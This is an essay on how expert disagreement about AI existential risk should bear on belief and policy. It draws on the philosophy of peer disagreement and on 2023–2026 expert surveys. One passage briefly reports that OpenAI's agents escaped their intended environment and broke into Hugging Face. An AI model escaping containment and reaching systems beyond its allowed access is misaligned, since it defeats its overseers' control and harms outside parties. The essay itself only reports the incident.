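# Expert disagreement as higher-order evidence in decisions about AI risk

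## What disagreement between experts is evidence of

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable severity, such as lasting disempowerment. Some put the chance near zero and others near certainty. The concerned camp gives it a substantial probability, and the skeptics give it a very small one. Both camps include accomplished researchers, and they still disagree after years of argument.

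Governments have to act while experts still disagree. A minister might have to decide, for example, whether companies should need a license before they train the most powerful AI models. One adviser warns that such systems could escape human control. Another, with equally good credentials, calls the danger science fiction and expects the country to lose an industry if it requires licenses. The minister cannot redo either adviser's work, but does know that they disagree. The epistemology of disagreement, a branch of the philosophy of knowledge and rational belief, studies whether and how knowing this should change one's opinions. Its standard examples are everyday ones, such as restaurant bills and weather forecasts, and it takes some care to work out how much of what philosophers conclude from them applies to the minister's case.

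### Evidence about the world and evidence about reasoning

A test result showing what an AI system does is first-order evidence about its dangers because it bears on them directly. Higher-order evidence bears on a claim indirectly, through whether one's evidence supports the claim or whether one has reasoned well about it. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, the philosopher Matheson gives the example of a reliable source who says that butter is healthier than margarine. This testimony is first-order evidence that butter is healthier. The listener then learns that the source has a strong financial interest in butter, which is evidence about how much the testimony was worth, not about butter itself. A minister who finds out that an adviser owns shares in an AI company is in the same position.

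The distinction is easy to illustrate but hard to define. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (a different essay with the same title), Chen and Worsnip try three definitions. They begin with higher-order propositions, which are claims about whether another claim is rational to believe or supported by the evidence. "AI will cause a catastrophe" is a first-order proposition, and "The evidence supports the view that AI will cause a catastrophe" is a higher-order one.

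One definition of higher-order evidence includes any evidence for or against a higher-order proposition. This is far too broad, because nearly all evidence would qualify. For example, a new poll with the Democrats well ahead in the 2024 US presidential race is ordinary first-order evidence that a Democrat will win. But it would also count as higher-order evidence, because anyone who sees it should grow more confident that their evidence supports a Democratic win.

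A narrower definition also requires that the evidence not count for or against the first-order claim. One of Chen and Worsnip's cases fits this definition well. A voter hopes for a Democratic victory and is very confident of one. A friend then shows the voter their track record of overrating the evidence for political outcomes they want. The record is a reason to think the voter's confidence is irrational, but it isn't evidence about which party will win.

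The narrower definition excludes cases that many philosophers treat as standard examples of higher-order evidence. Suppose Sherlock Holmes, who is extremely reliable about what clues support, inspects a murder scene with a companion and remarks that the evidence they have just seen strongly supports the hypothesis that the priest did it. Holmes has not said that the priest is guilty, and his remark would still be true if the clues were misleading and the priest innocent. But hypotheses that the evidence supports are more often true than not, so the remark is also some evidence of the priest's guilt, which is why the narrower definition has to exclude it.

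Chen and Worsnip settle on a definition based on how evidence bears on a claim. Evidence is higher-order with respect to a claim if it supports or counts against a higher-order proposition about that claim, and if it bears on what to believe about the claim because it does so. Holmes's remark qualifies because it points to the priest only by indicating what the clues support. The voter's track record also qualifies because it lowers the voter's confidence only by raising doubt about the voter's reasoning. The poll doesn't qualify, since it bears on the election directly. The definition also allows a single piece of evidence to bear on the same claim in both ways.

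Disagreement between equals is arguably higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has assessed their evidence. Suppose two people share their evidence, are equally good at assessing it, and reach different conclusions. If any body of evidence makes only one attitude toward a claim rational, an assumption known as uniqueness, then at least one of them has reasoned badly, and each must allow at least a 50 percent chance that they did. Taken alone, this discovery takes away support from a belief without lending any to its opposite. Someone can reason badly and still be right, and there is no general reason to think that people misjudge evidence more often in favor of falsehoods than of truths.

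Chen and Worsnip find it hard to accept that a dissenting equal provides only higher-order evidence, and they seem right. When a generally reliable person says that something is false, this is some evidence that it is false, much as a reading from a reliable instrument would be, even if the listener has already made up their mind. Dissent is therefore also testimony, which is first-order evidence. This argument needs weaker assumptions. It works even if uniqueness is false, as many philosophers think it is, and it does not require the two people to be equals. The speaker only has to be generally reliable, although even that is a substantive assumption on a question like AI catastrophe, where nobody has a record of past successes.

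### Peers and the restaurant bill

Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone about as likely as oneself to judge a question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect this likelihood, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and notes that peers need not match on every factor, since a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. Peers also don't need to have the same evidence. A researcher who has seen a company's unpublished test results and a historian who knows how earlier technologies spread could be peers on AI risk if their evidence were equally good.

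"About as likely" can mean two things, which the encyclopedia illustrates with two cases. In the first, someone is sure that global warming is happening and thinks a friend, Taylor, is just as likely to judge the matter correctly, largely because Taylor respects the same scientific consensus. If Taylor turned out to deny global warming, this person would put the odds at 95 to 5 that Taylor was the one who was wrong. Taylor is a likelihood peer, someone judged equally likely to be right before their answer is known. In the second case, Danny and Janice have done the same mathematics homework for years. When their answers have differed, Danny has been right 40 percent of the time, Janice 40 percent, and neither of them 20 percent. Janice is a conditional peer because Danny should expect her to be as likely as he is to be right *if they disagree*.

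Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer conditionally, as someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. He thinks it would be odd to call someone an equal on a question while expecting them to be the one more likely to be mistaken in any disagreement. This definition is the useful one for AI risk because everyone involved already knows that experts disagree. A skeptic who calls a concerned colleague "as able as I am, and wrong about this" may sincerely believe the colleague is as able, but is not treating the colleague as a conditional peer.

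Conciliationism is the view that a person who learns that a peer disagrees should move their confidence toward the peer's. In its strictest form, the equal weight view, peers who give a claim probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 should both end up at 0.5. The steadfast view is that a person may keep their confidence despite a peer's disagreement. Some of its defenders hold that a person who has in fact read the evidence correctly need not change their confidence just because someone else misread it.

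The example that dominates this literature comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five people finish dinner, agree on a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. Christensen does the sum in his head and gets $43 each. His friend gets $45. The two have divided bills this way for years, they usually agree, and when they have differed each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight or has had more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. (He should not start believing in $44. What the friends split is their confidence, not the bill.)

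A short calculation supports that verdict. Suppose Christensen and his friend each get the sum right 99 percent of the time, make mistakes independently, and never arrive at the same wrong answer. Over 10,000 dinners, only Christensen will be right about 99 times, only the friend will be right about 99 times, and both will be wrong about once. They disagree at 199 dinners, and he is right at 99 of those. So when the friend disagrees, his confidence in $43 should drop from 99 percent to just under 50 percent. In general, if each has accuracy *p*, the chance that he is right given a disagreement is *p*/(1 + *p*), which cannot exceed one half however accurate they both are.

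There are exceptions. If the friend had announced $450 each, more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks he could have stayed almost as confident in his own answer. Checking that no share exceeds the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. The other camp's figure may seem just as absurd to an AI researcher, but Elga uses a similar case to point out that each party may see the other's answer that way. If they do, and each has been right equally often in past standoffs of that sort, then the two are again equally likely to be right.

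The restaurant case should be applied to AI risk with care, mainly because nobody has a tally of past standoffs about AI catastrophe. The diners can also check their answers with a calculator. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* contrasts disputes that are easily settled, such as one over the spelling of "ignominious", which a dictionary will end, with a dispute between two paleontologists over the fate of the Neanderthals, where the evidence is equivocal and no easy resolution is in sight. The AI dispute is like the paleontologists', with the added difficulty that the event that would prove the concerned camp right would come too late to inform anybody's policy. Another of Christensen's examples lies somewhere in between. Two meteorologists apply the same models to the same data, and one arrives at a 55 percent chance of rain and the other at 45. Applying the models takes judgment, as forecasting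 AI does, but the meteorologists have scores from earlier forecasts that show them to be equals.

### The expert in the dispute and the outsider watching it

Unlike the minister, Christensen's diner is a party to the disagreement. This changes what the disagreement is evidence of, because higher-order evidence often bears only on the person whose reasoning is in doubt. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines someone who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that ruins most people's performance on such puzzles while leaving them feeling clear-headed. The solver should become much less confident in their answer, but a friend who knows about the drug and drank none of it has no reason to revise their own answer to the same puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* makes the same point with a pilot who works out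 that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough for thin air to impair judgment. The altitude gives the pilot a reason to doubt the calculation, but it gives no such reason to someone on the ground reading the same dials.

An AI researcher who learns that an able colleague rejects their estimate gains both a piece of testimony and a reason to doubt their own reasoning. A minister who has made no estimate has no such reasoning to doubt, so for them the experts' opinions are mainly conflicting testimony.

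Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that unanimity among experts, such as chemists' agreement that the benzene molecule has six carbon atoms in a ring, gives laypeople good reason to credit them with knowledge. When experts contradict each other, at most one side can know. Since laypeople cannot tell which side that is, they should for practical purposes treat all the disputants as having opinion at best. One camp might still know the truth about AI, but the minister is not entitled to assume that any particular camp does.

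The split also suggests that the available findings do not settle the question, since if they did, most competent people who had studied them would probably agree. This inference can fail, because a dispute may also persist when one side has a stake in the answer or when the two sides have seen different evidence. Even if the question is unsettled, that alone does not justify a probability of 50 percent. The diner had reason to give each of two answers about half his confidence because they were backed by equal track records. A minister whose advisers say 1 percent and 40 percent has no comparable reason to choose 50 percent or any other number.

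Disagreement also makes it harder to know whose testimony deserves weight. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, observes that where people disagree widely about a subject, they often disagree just as much about who the experts are, which leaves an outsider with no undisputed way to identify them. This is more damaging if the outsider treats an expert as an authority, whose word replaces the outsider's own reasons, because everything then depends on picking the right one. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose word the listener weighs with everything else.

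Lackey takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman a distinction between the main questions of a field and secondary questions about what evidence and arguments bear on them. People who disagree completely about the morality of abortion mostly agree that the mother's rights and the personhood of the fetus are central to the question. Similarly, a minister could get a decent account of the evidence and arguments that matter in the AI dispute from a good adviser in either camp, but still be unable to say which camp is right.

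### Believing and doing

So far the question has been what to believe, but the minister must decide whether to require the license. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dispute over whether a claim is true a belief-disagreement and a dispute over what to do an action-disagreement. Its example is a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues all regard it as a close call. One can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but one can only perform an action or not perform it. Laksha should probably suspend judgment about which option is best, but if she spends days investigating, she has chosen not to operate during those days. Similarly, a minister who puts off the license until the experts agree has decided to let companies train without one until then.

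A change in belief can still change what one ought to do, by making considerations other than probability decisive. Christensen describes two doctors with a gravely ill patient and two theories of the illness, each calling for a different treatment. One doctor is 65 percent confident in theory A, the other is 65 percent confident in theory B, and the treatment for A is excruciating. The first doctor should prescribe it anyway, because at 65 percent it offers the better chance of saving the patient's life. If that doctor then gives the colleague's view equal weight, the doctor's confidence in A falls to 50 percent. Assuming each treatment works equally well when its theory is true, both now offer the same chance of survival, so the doctor should choose the treatment for B to spare the patient the pain.

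The minister's decision likewise depends on costs and values, over which AI researchers have no special authority. Fileva makes this point about epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020. Their advice rested partly on weighing infections against economic and psychological harm, and training in epidemiology does not make anyone an expert in that weighing. So advisers can agree about probabilities and still disagree about policy. They can also support the same policy for very different probabilities, as when advisers who put the risk at 1 percent and at 40 percent might both want companies to report serious accidents.

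The minister could respond in four ways. The first is to suspend judgment, neither believing nor disbelieving that AI will bring catastrophe and, in a stronger form, declining to assign it a single probability. The second is to defer to whichever camp seems better placed to know. The third is to pool the experts' probabilities into one figure by a stated rule such as averaging. The fourth is to take precautions, acting against a serious possible harm before science has established it. The first three each produce a state of belief, so the minister still has to decide about the license. Precaution is a rule for making that decision.

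## How far AI researchers disagree about catastrophe

In surveys, AI researchers have given answers like those of the minister's two advisers, one at 1 percent and the other at 40. Some have given answers well below 1 percent or well above 40. But the surveys reached different people and used different questions, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from those differences.

### What recent surveys found

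For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. Assuming slow progress, with AI in 2030 still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI by 2030 able to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert's figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

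These medians don't show how far apart the experts were. A panel could have a median of 10 percent because nearly everyone agrees on 10, or because nearly half say 1, nearly half say 40 and a few fall in between.

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Of those who replied, 59 agreed to share their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent and the full range from 5 to 95 percent, with nine people answering 70 percent or more. People who choose to work on a danger have usually concluded that it is serious, so the lack of answers near zero is less surprising than the extent of the disagreement.

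Few AI researchers name extinction as their main concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent prioritized existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, breaks down the 3,718 answers, which the team at University College London (UCL) sorted by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). More people named hype about AI (5.1) than existential risk (3.4). Related worries were counted separately, including AI control and alignment with human values (4.0), the arrival of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0) and human disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk brings the total to only about one in ten.

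### Why the figures are not comparable

One researcher could agree with all three results. She might think rapid AI progress would bring a 10 percent chance of mass death by 2100, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25 percent, and still worry most about misinformation because she already sees it happening.

The 10 and the 25 percent are compatible because they are estimates for different events. An AI-caused pandemic that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe under the institute's definition but not under the summit's. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, the reverse would be true. The summit question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and at least one attendee had nuclear war in mind.

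The institute's figures also depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose two people accept both of its medians for 2100, 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, and assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. If one of them gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, they should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If the other gives it an 80 percent chance, they should put the risk at 8.4 percent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

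The UCL answers contain no probabilities. A researcher who names job losses may also think extinction is 10 percent likely, and one who names extinction may think it very unlikely but too terrible to ignore. The result therefore doesn't show that 3 percent of researchers believe in the risk and 97 percent dismiss it.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to compare when researchers define "catastrophic" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons before revising. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the panel on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities,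 such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues counted any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, as well as comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The institute's much lower estimate, 1 percent by 2030, uses a threshold of a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million deaths.

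### The 2023 survey and its wording

In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published in six leading AI venues. The survey asked them to assume that there would one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Later, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

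| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
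| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people who answered the question about control gave higher figures. Some of the difference may be chance, since different people answered each question. The medians, 10 percent for the question about control and 5 percent for the general one, also exaggerate the difference. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double even though the share saying at least 10 percent rises only from 47 to 51 percent.

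The wording of the question affected predicted dates much more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although occupations are largely made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The year someone quotes as the field's opinion can therefore vary greatly depending on which question they choose.

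Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Most of the pessimists likewise gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The respondents therefore didn't divide neatly into concerned and skeptical camps. The typical respondent was unsure, and respondents differed in how unsure they were. A minority gave extremely bad outcomes a very high probability, which helped raise the mean to 9 percent.

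These answers are now three years old. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, so opinion does not always move toward greater alarm. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

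### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He says almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

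This is a fair complaint about the question on long-run impact, but the three questions about extinction contain no such assumption, and the answers to them were at least as high. (Respondents had already answered the other question by then, which may have influenced them.)

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objects that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. He also objects that such speculation distracts from urgent problems that AI causes now. His first objection is hard to answer, since AI Impacts itself concedes that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may make up only a small share of them.

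Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. She adds in the FAQ that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to relax, but even rough guesses from researchers are enough to show that it is false. She does not claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts.

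Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, especially because AI Impacts has received money from funders concerned about AI risk. Grace has good evidence that this bias didn't produce the 5 percent median. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. About 15 percent of the researchers she contacted took part, compared with 4 percent in the UCL survey, so anyone who rejects her results because of who responded has even more reason to distrust the UCL results.

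But the evidence that clears Grace of bias also helps Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same median as the whole group, then the median is weak testimony about the answer. (Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found less concern among experts who knew little about AI safety, so the two groups may not always agree.)

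There is also some doubt about what people mean by a small percentage. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than answers to a different prompt. Grace replies that researchers who had a tiny number in mind would have written 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that this effect has been found only once. Both points are reasonable, but they don't establish which format brings out people's real opinions, and a minister should not give much weight to the difference between 5 percent and 2.

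### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes what followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and called on companies and countries to jointly slow the most advanced AI development.

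Researchers outside Anthropic gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

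Hubinger's figure is well above the typical expert's, even allowing for differences in wording. Extinction within a decade would also count as a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2050, so Hubinger must think such a catastrophe is more than 10 percent likely too. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance at 5 percent, and only on the assumption of rapid progress.

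But that panel answered in May and June, before OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same experts might give higher figures today. The September warnings don't show whether they would, because people who think extinction is likely have much more reason to speak up than people who think the risk is negligible.

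Franzen reports that President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the warnings. Franzen also rejects them, arguing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. None of the three is an AI researcher. Dietterich and van Erven are AI researchers, but they were objecting to a survey more than two years earlier, so their comments should not be treated as a reply to Hubinger or Christiano.

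### Probability, timing, definition and policy

Some of the disagreement is about probability alone, since it remains when everyone considers the same event and date. Grace and colleagues cite Karger's 2022 results for human extinction from AI by 2100, in which the median forecast was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The gap was far wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 150 times the skeptical group's 0.12 percent.

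Disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive explains only a small part of the disagreement about risk. Faster progress does raise people's estimates of risk, and forecasters on both sides told the institute that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. But at the February summit, attendees who expected human-level AI sooner were only slightly more worried than the rest. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, so differences in expected dates accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates.

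Definitions matter more, because two people could expect the same future and report very different risks. One summit attendee put the risk of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

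Superforecasters are usually more skeptical than experts about extinction from AI, but this order can reverse when the threshold for harm is lower. The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62 percent, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent. So someone can doubt that AI will end humanity and still expect it to do serious harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether a disaster would keep growing. Some of the institute's forecasters expected earlier accidents to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the world's population.

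Researchers' policy preferences don't follow directly from their estimates of the risk. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Yet 47 percent of those who received the general question about extinction or disempowerment gave it at least a 10 percent chance. Since the organizers assigned the questions at random, at least 12 percent of respondents must have seen a risk that high without preferring slower progress. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which 70 percent wanted society to prioritize more.

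In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Signatories did not have to estimate the chance of extinction, only to believe that the world may need the option to slow down. The Trump administration's objection to a pause did not depend on such an estimate either. Axios reports that the Treasury answered that the United States can't pause because China won't.

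## The case for suspending judgment

Even when experts consider the same event and date, some think an AI catastrophe is more than a hundred times as likely as others do. One response is to admit that nobody knows. Some philosophers reach this conclusion by asking what a person should believe when equally able people disagree. Some critics of AI forecasting reach it by examining where the probabilities come from, and they would distrust the numbers even if the experts agreed.

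### From disagreement to agnosticism

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman describes a class he taught in which religious and atheist students readily agreed that reasonable people can disagree. He asks whether epistemic peers can still reasonably disagree after they have discussed a question and shared all their evidence, and concludes that they can't.

Feldman's main example is a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them is guilty. Her evidence against Lefty counts in Righty's favor, and vice versa, so she should suspend judgment rather than pick a suspect. Feldman takes this to support uniqueness. If he is right, two detectives with the same evidence can't both be reasonable when one accuses Lefty and the other accuses Righty.

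People who disagree rarely have the same evidence, but Feldman thinks this changes little. Suppose one detective has seen only the evidence against Lefty and believes him guilty. When she hears that a colleague has equally good evidence against Righty, she should suspend judgment even before seeing it, because learning that such evidence exists is itself evidence. Feldman treats private intuitions in the same way. Two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window, and one seems to see the dean on the lawn while the other sees nobody. Once they have told each other this, neither may assume that the other's eyes are at fault. Similarly, if one AI researcher finds it obvious that a superhuman system would escape control, and an equally able colleague finds it obvious that engineers would catch the problem in time, the feeling of obviousness can't settle which of them is right.

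Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* formulates a principle called Independence, under which people may not rely on the reasoning behind their own opinion on a disputed question when deciding how much weight a dissenter's opinion deserves. The principle rules out reasoning such as "My colleague says the danger is negligible. But the danger is serious, so she is wrong and I can ignore her." Without some such principle, a layperson could dismiss a whole field of experts by reasoning that they were all mistaken. A researcher may still discount a critic for reasons that don't depend on the disputed argument, for example because the critic has spent little time on the question or owns shares in an AI company.

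The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference with a peer throws evidence away. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2. One peer, Right, reads it correctly, and another, Wrong, arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, as though it didn't matter who had read the evidence properly. Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the correct response to one piece of evidence, the peer's dissent, and doesn't excuse anyone from responding correctly to the rest. Wrong should also have corrected the original mistake. Right made no mistake but was misled by a peer's error, which can happen to anyone who takes evidence seriously. This answers Kelly, but it also means accepting that conciliating will sometimes move people away from the correct answer.

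A few more steps lead to agnosticism about AI risk. Suppose a researcher believes that the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent, and she knows that people as able and well informed as she is reject this. She can't dismiss them by repeating the argument they reject, and she has no independent reason to think that the mistake is theirs rather than hers. She should therefore suspend judgment about whether the chance exceeds 10 percent, and so should a colleague who was sure that it doesn't. Feldman would exempt disputes in which one side is simply mistaken, as he thinks defenders of astrology are, but not those in which any fair-minded person would admit that informed and thoughtful people disagree.

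The argument for suspending judgment is weakest when people disagree about background assumptions. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, objects that Feldman treats such disputes as if they were ordinary cases of weighing evidence. AI experts do differ in their background assumptions. For example, some trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while others doubt that such arguments are any use. Feldman holds that once people have shared their starting points, each of them needs a reason to prefer their own. But nobody can give an independent reason for every assumption they reason from. And the more of her outlook the researcher has to set aside, the less she has left for judging whether her opponents are her peers.

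### The charge that conciliationism undermines itself

Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism. According to Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), most of the attention the view has received has been negative, so conciliationists should doubt it by their own standard. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is less confident in the view than he would be if every excellent epistemologist accepted it, but probably a bit more confident than it implies he should be.

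Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, describes a problem that arises when conciliationism is applied to a disagreement about conciliationism itself. Connie is 99 percent confident in conciliationism. She meets Steadman, a philosopher she regards as her equal, who is just as confident in the steadfast view, so she drops to about 50 percent. But she now gives the steadfast view an even chance of being correct, and under that view she could have stayed at 99. If she weights the two rules equally, she should go back up to about 75. She then favors conciliationism again, so she should come down to about 62, and so on.

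The philosopher Matt Weiner calculated where such a process could settle. If Connie starts certain of conciliationism and ends with confidence *c*, then *c* = *c* × 0.5 + (1 − *c*) × 1, which gives *c* = 2/3. Christensen finds even this stable answer strange, because Connie lowers her confidence in conciliationism to the extent she thinks it is true and raises it to the extent she thinks it is false.

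The problem spreads to her other beliefs. Suppose the AI researcher was 90 percent confident that the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in ten, and peers' dissent has brought her down to 50. She then learns that many good philosophers reject conciliationism and, as conciliationism requires, loses confidence in it. She now has less reason to have given way about AI, so she should move part of the way back toward 90. But conciliationism still requires her to stay at 50, so applying it to itself leads her to violate it about AI. Elga once took this to refute conciliationism in its general form. He proposed that conciliationists give way on almost everything except how to respond to disagreement. Christensen rejects this exception because people work out their views about disagreement by the same fallible reasoning they use on other hard questions, and they have no grounds for thinking themselves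 infallible on this one.

Christensen argues instead that the charge would apply even to very modest rules. Someone might reach a conclusion about a complex issue after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many people, most of them smarter, have studied it at length and independently and unanimously concluded the opposite. Surely that person should become less confident. But even a rule requiring only that would count against itself if enough smart people rejected it. Christensen concludes that rationality involves several ideals that can conflict, including respecting evidence of one's own mistakes and believing what one thinks the evidence supports. A person may be unable to satisfy both when the dispute is about the rules of belief themselves.

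A doctor who learns that she is badly sleep-deprived and that many rested colleagues reject her diagnosis probably should not stand by it just because nobody has a flawless theory of self-doubt. But conciliationists who accept this reasoning must also have some doubt about whether disagreement requires them to suspend judgment.

### Suspecting without believing

Critics also complain that conciliationism would leave people without convictions. Many of the questions people care about in politics, religion and morality are controversial, and their opinions on them are part of who they are. Carter's *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism* accepts that people should withhold judgment on many such questions but denies that this makes them "spineless".

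Carter thinks philosophers have overlooked attitudes weaker than belief. On a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, you might rule out one or two options each time and lean slightly toward one of the rest. It would be rash to believe that each of your answers is right, but reasonable to suspect it. Someone who suspects a claim accepts a greater risk of error for a better chance of holding true opinions. You still need some reason to suspect a claim, and you have none for the claim that the number of spiders in the room is even.

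In Carter's view, belief is too risky when experts are split roughly evenly on a question central to their subject. Historians might disagree about whether Ernest Shackleton's stranded Antarctic crew ate more seals or more penguins, but this gives nobody a reason to doubt that Shackleton tried to reach the South Pole. Experts on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, by contrast, are sharply divided over how best to manage it, so other people should at most suspect that a particular approach is best.

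The dispute over AI catastrophe is about a central question, but whether experts are evenly split depends on the claim. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers were almost evenly split over whether the risk is at least 10 percent, but the typical estimate was far below 50 percent. Carter's argument supports suspending judgment about how large the risk is, but it doesn't support treating catastrophe as 50 percent likely.

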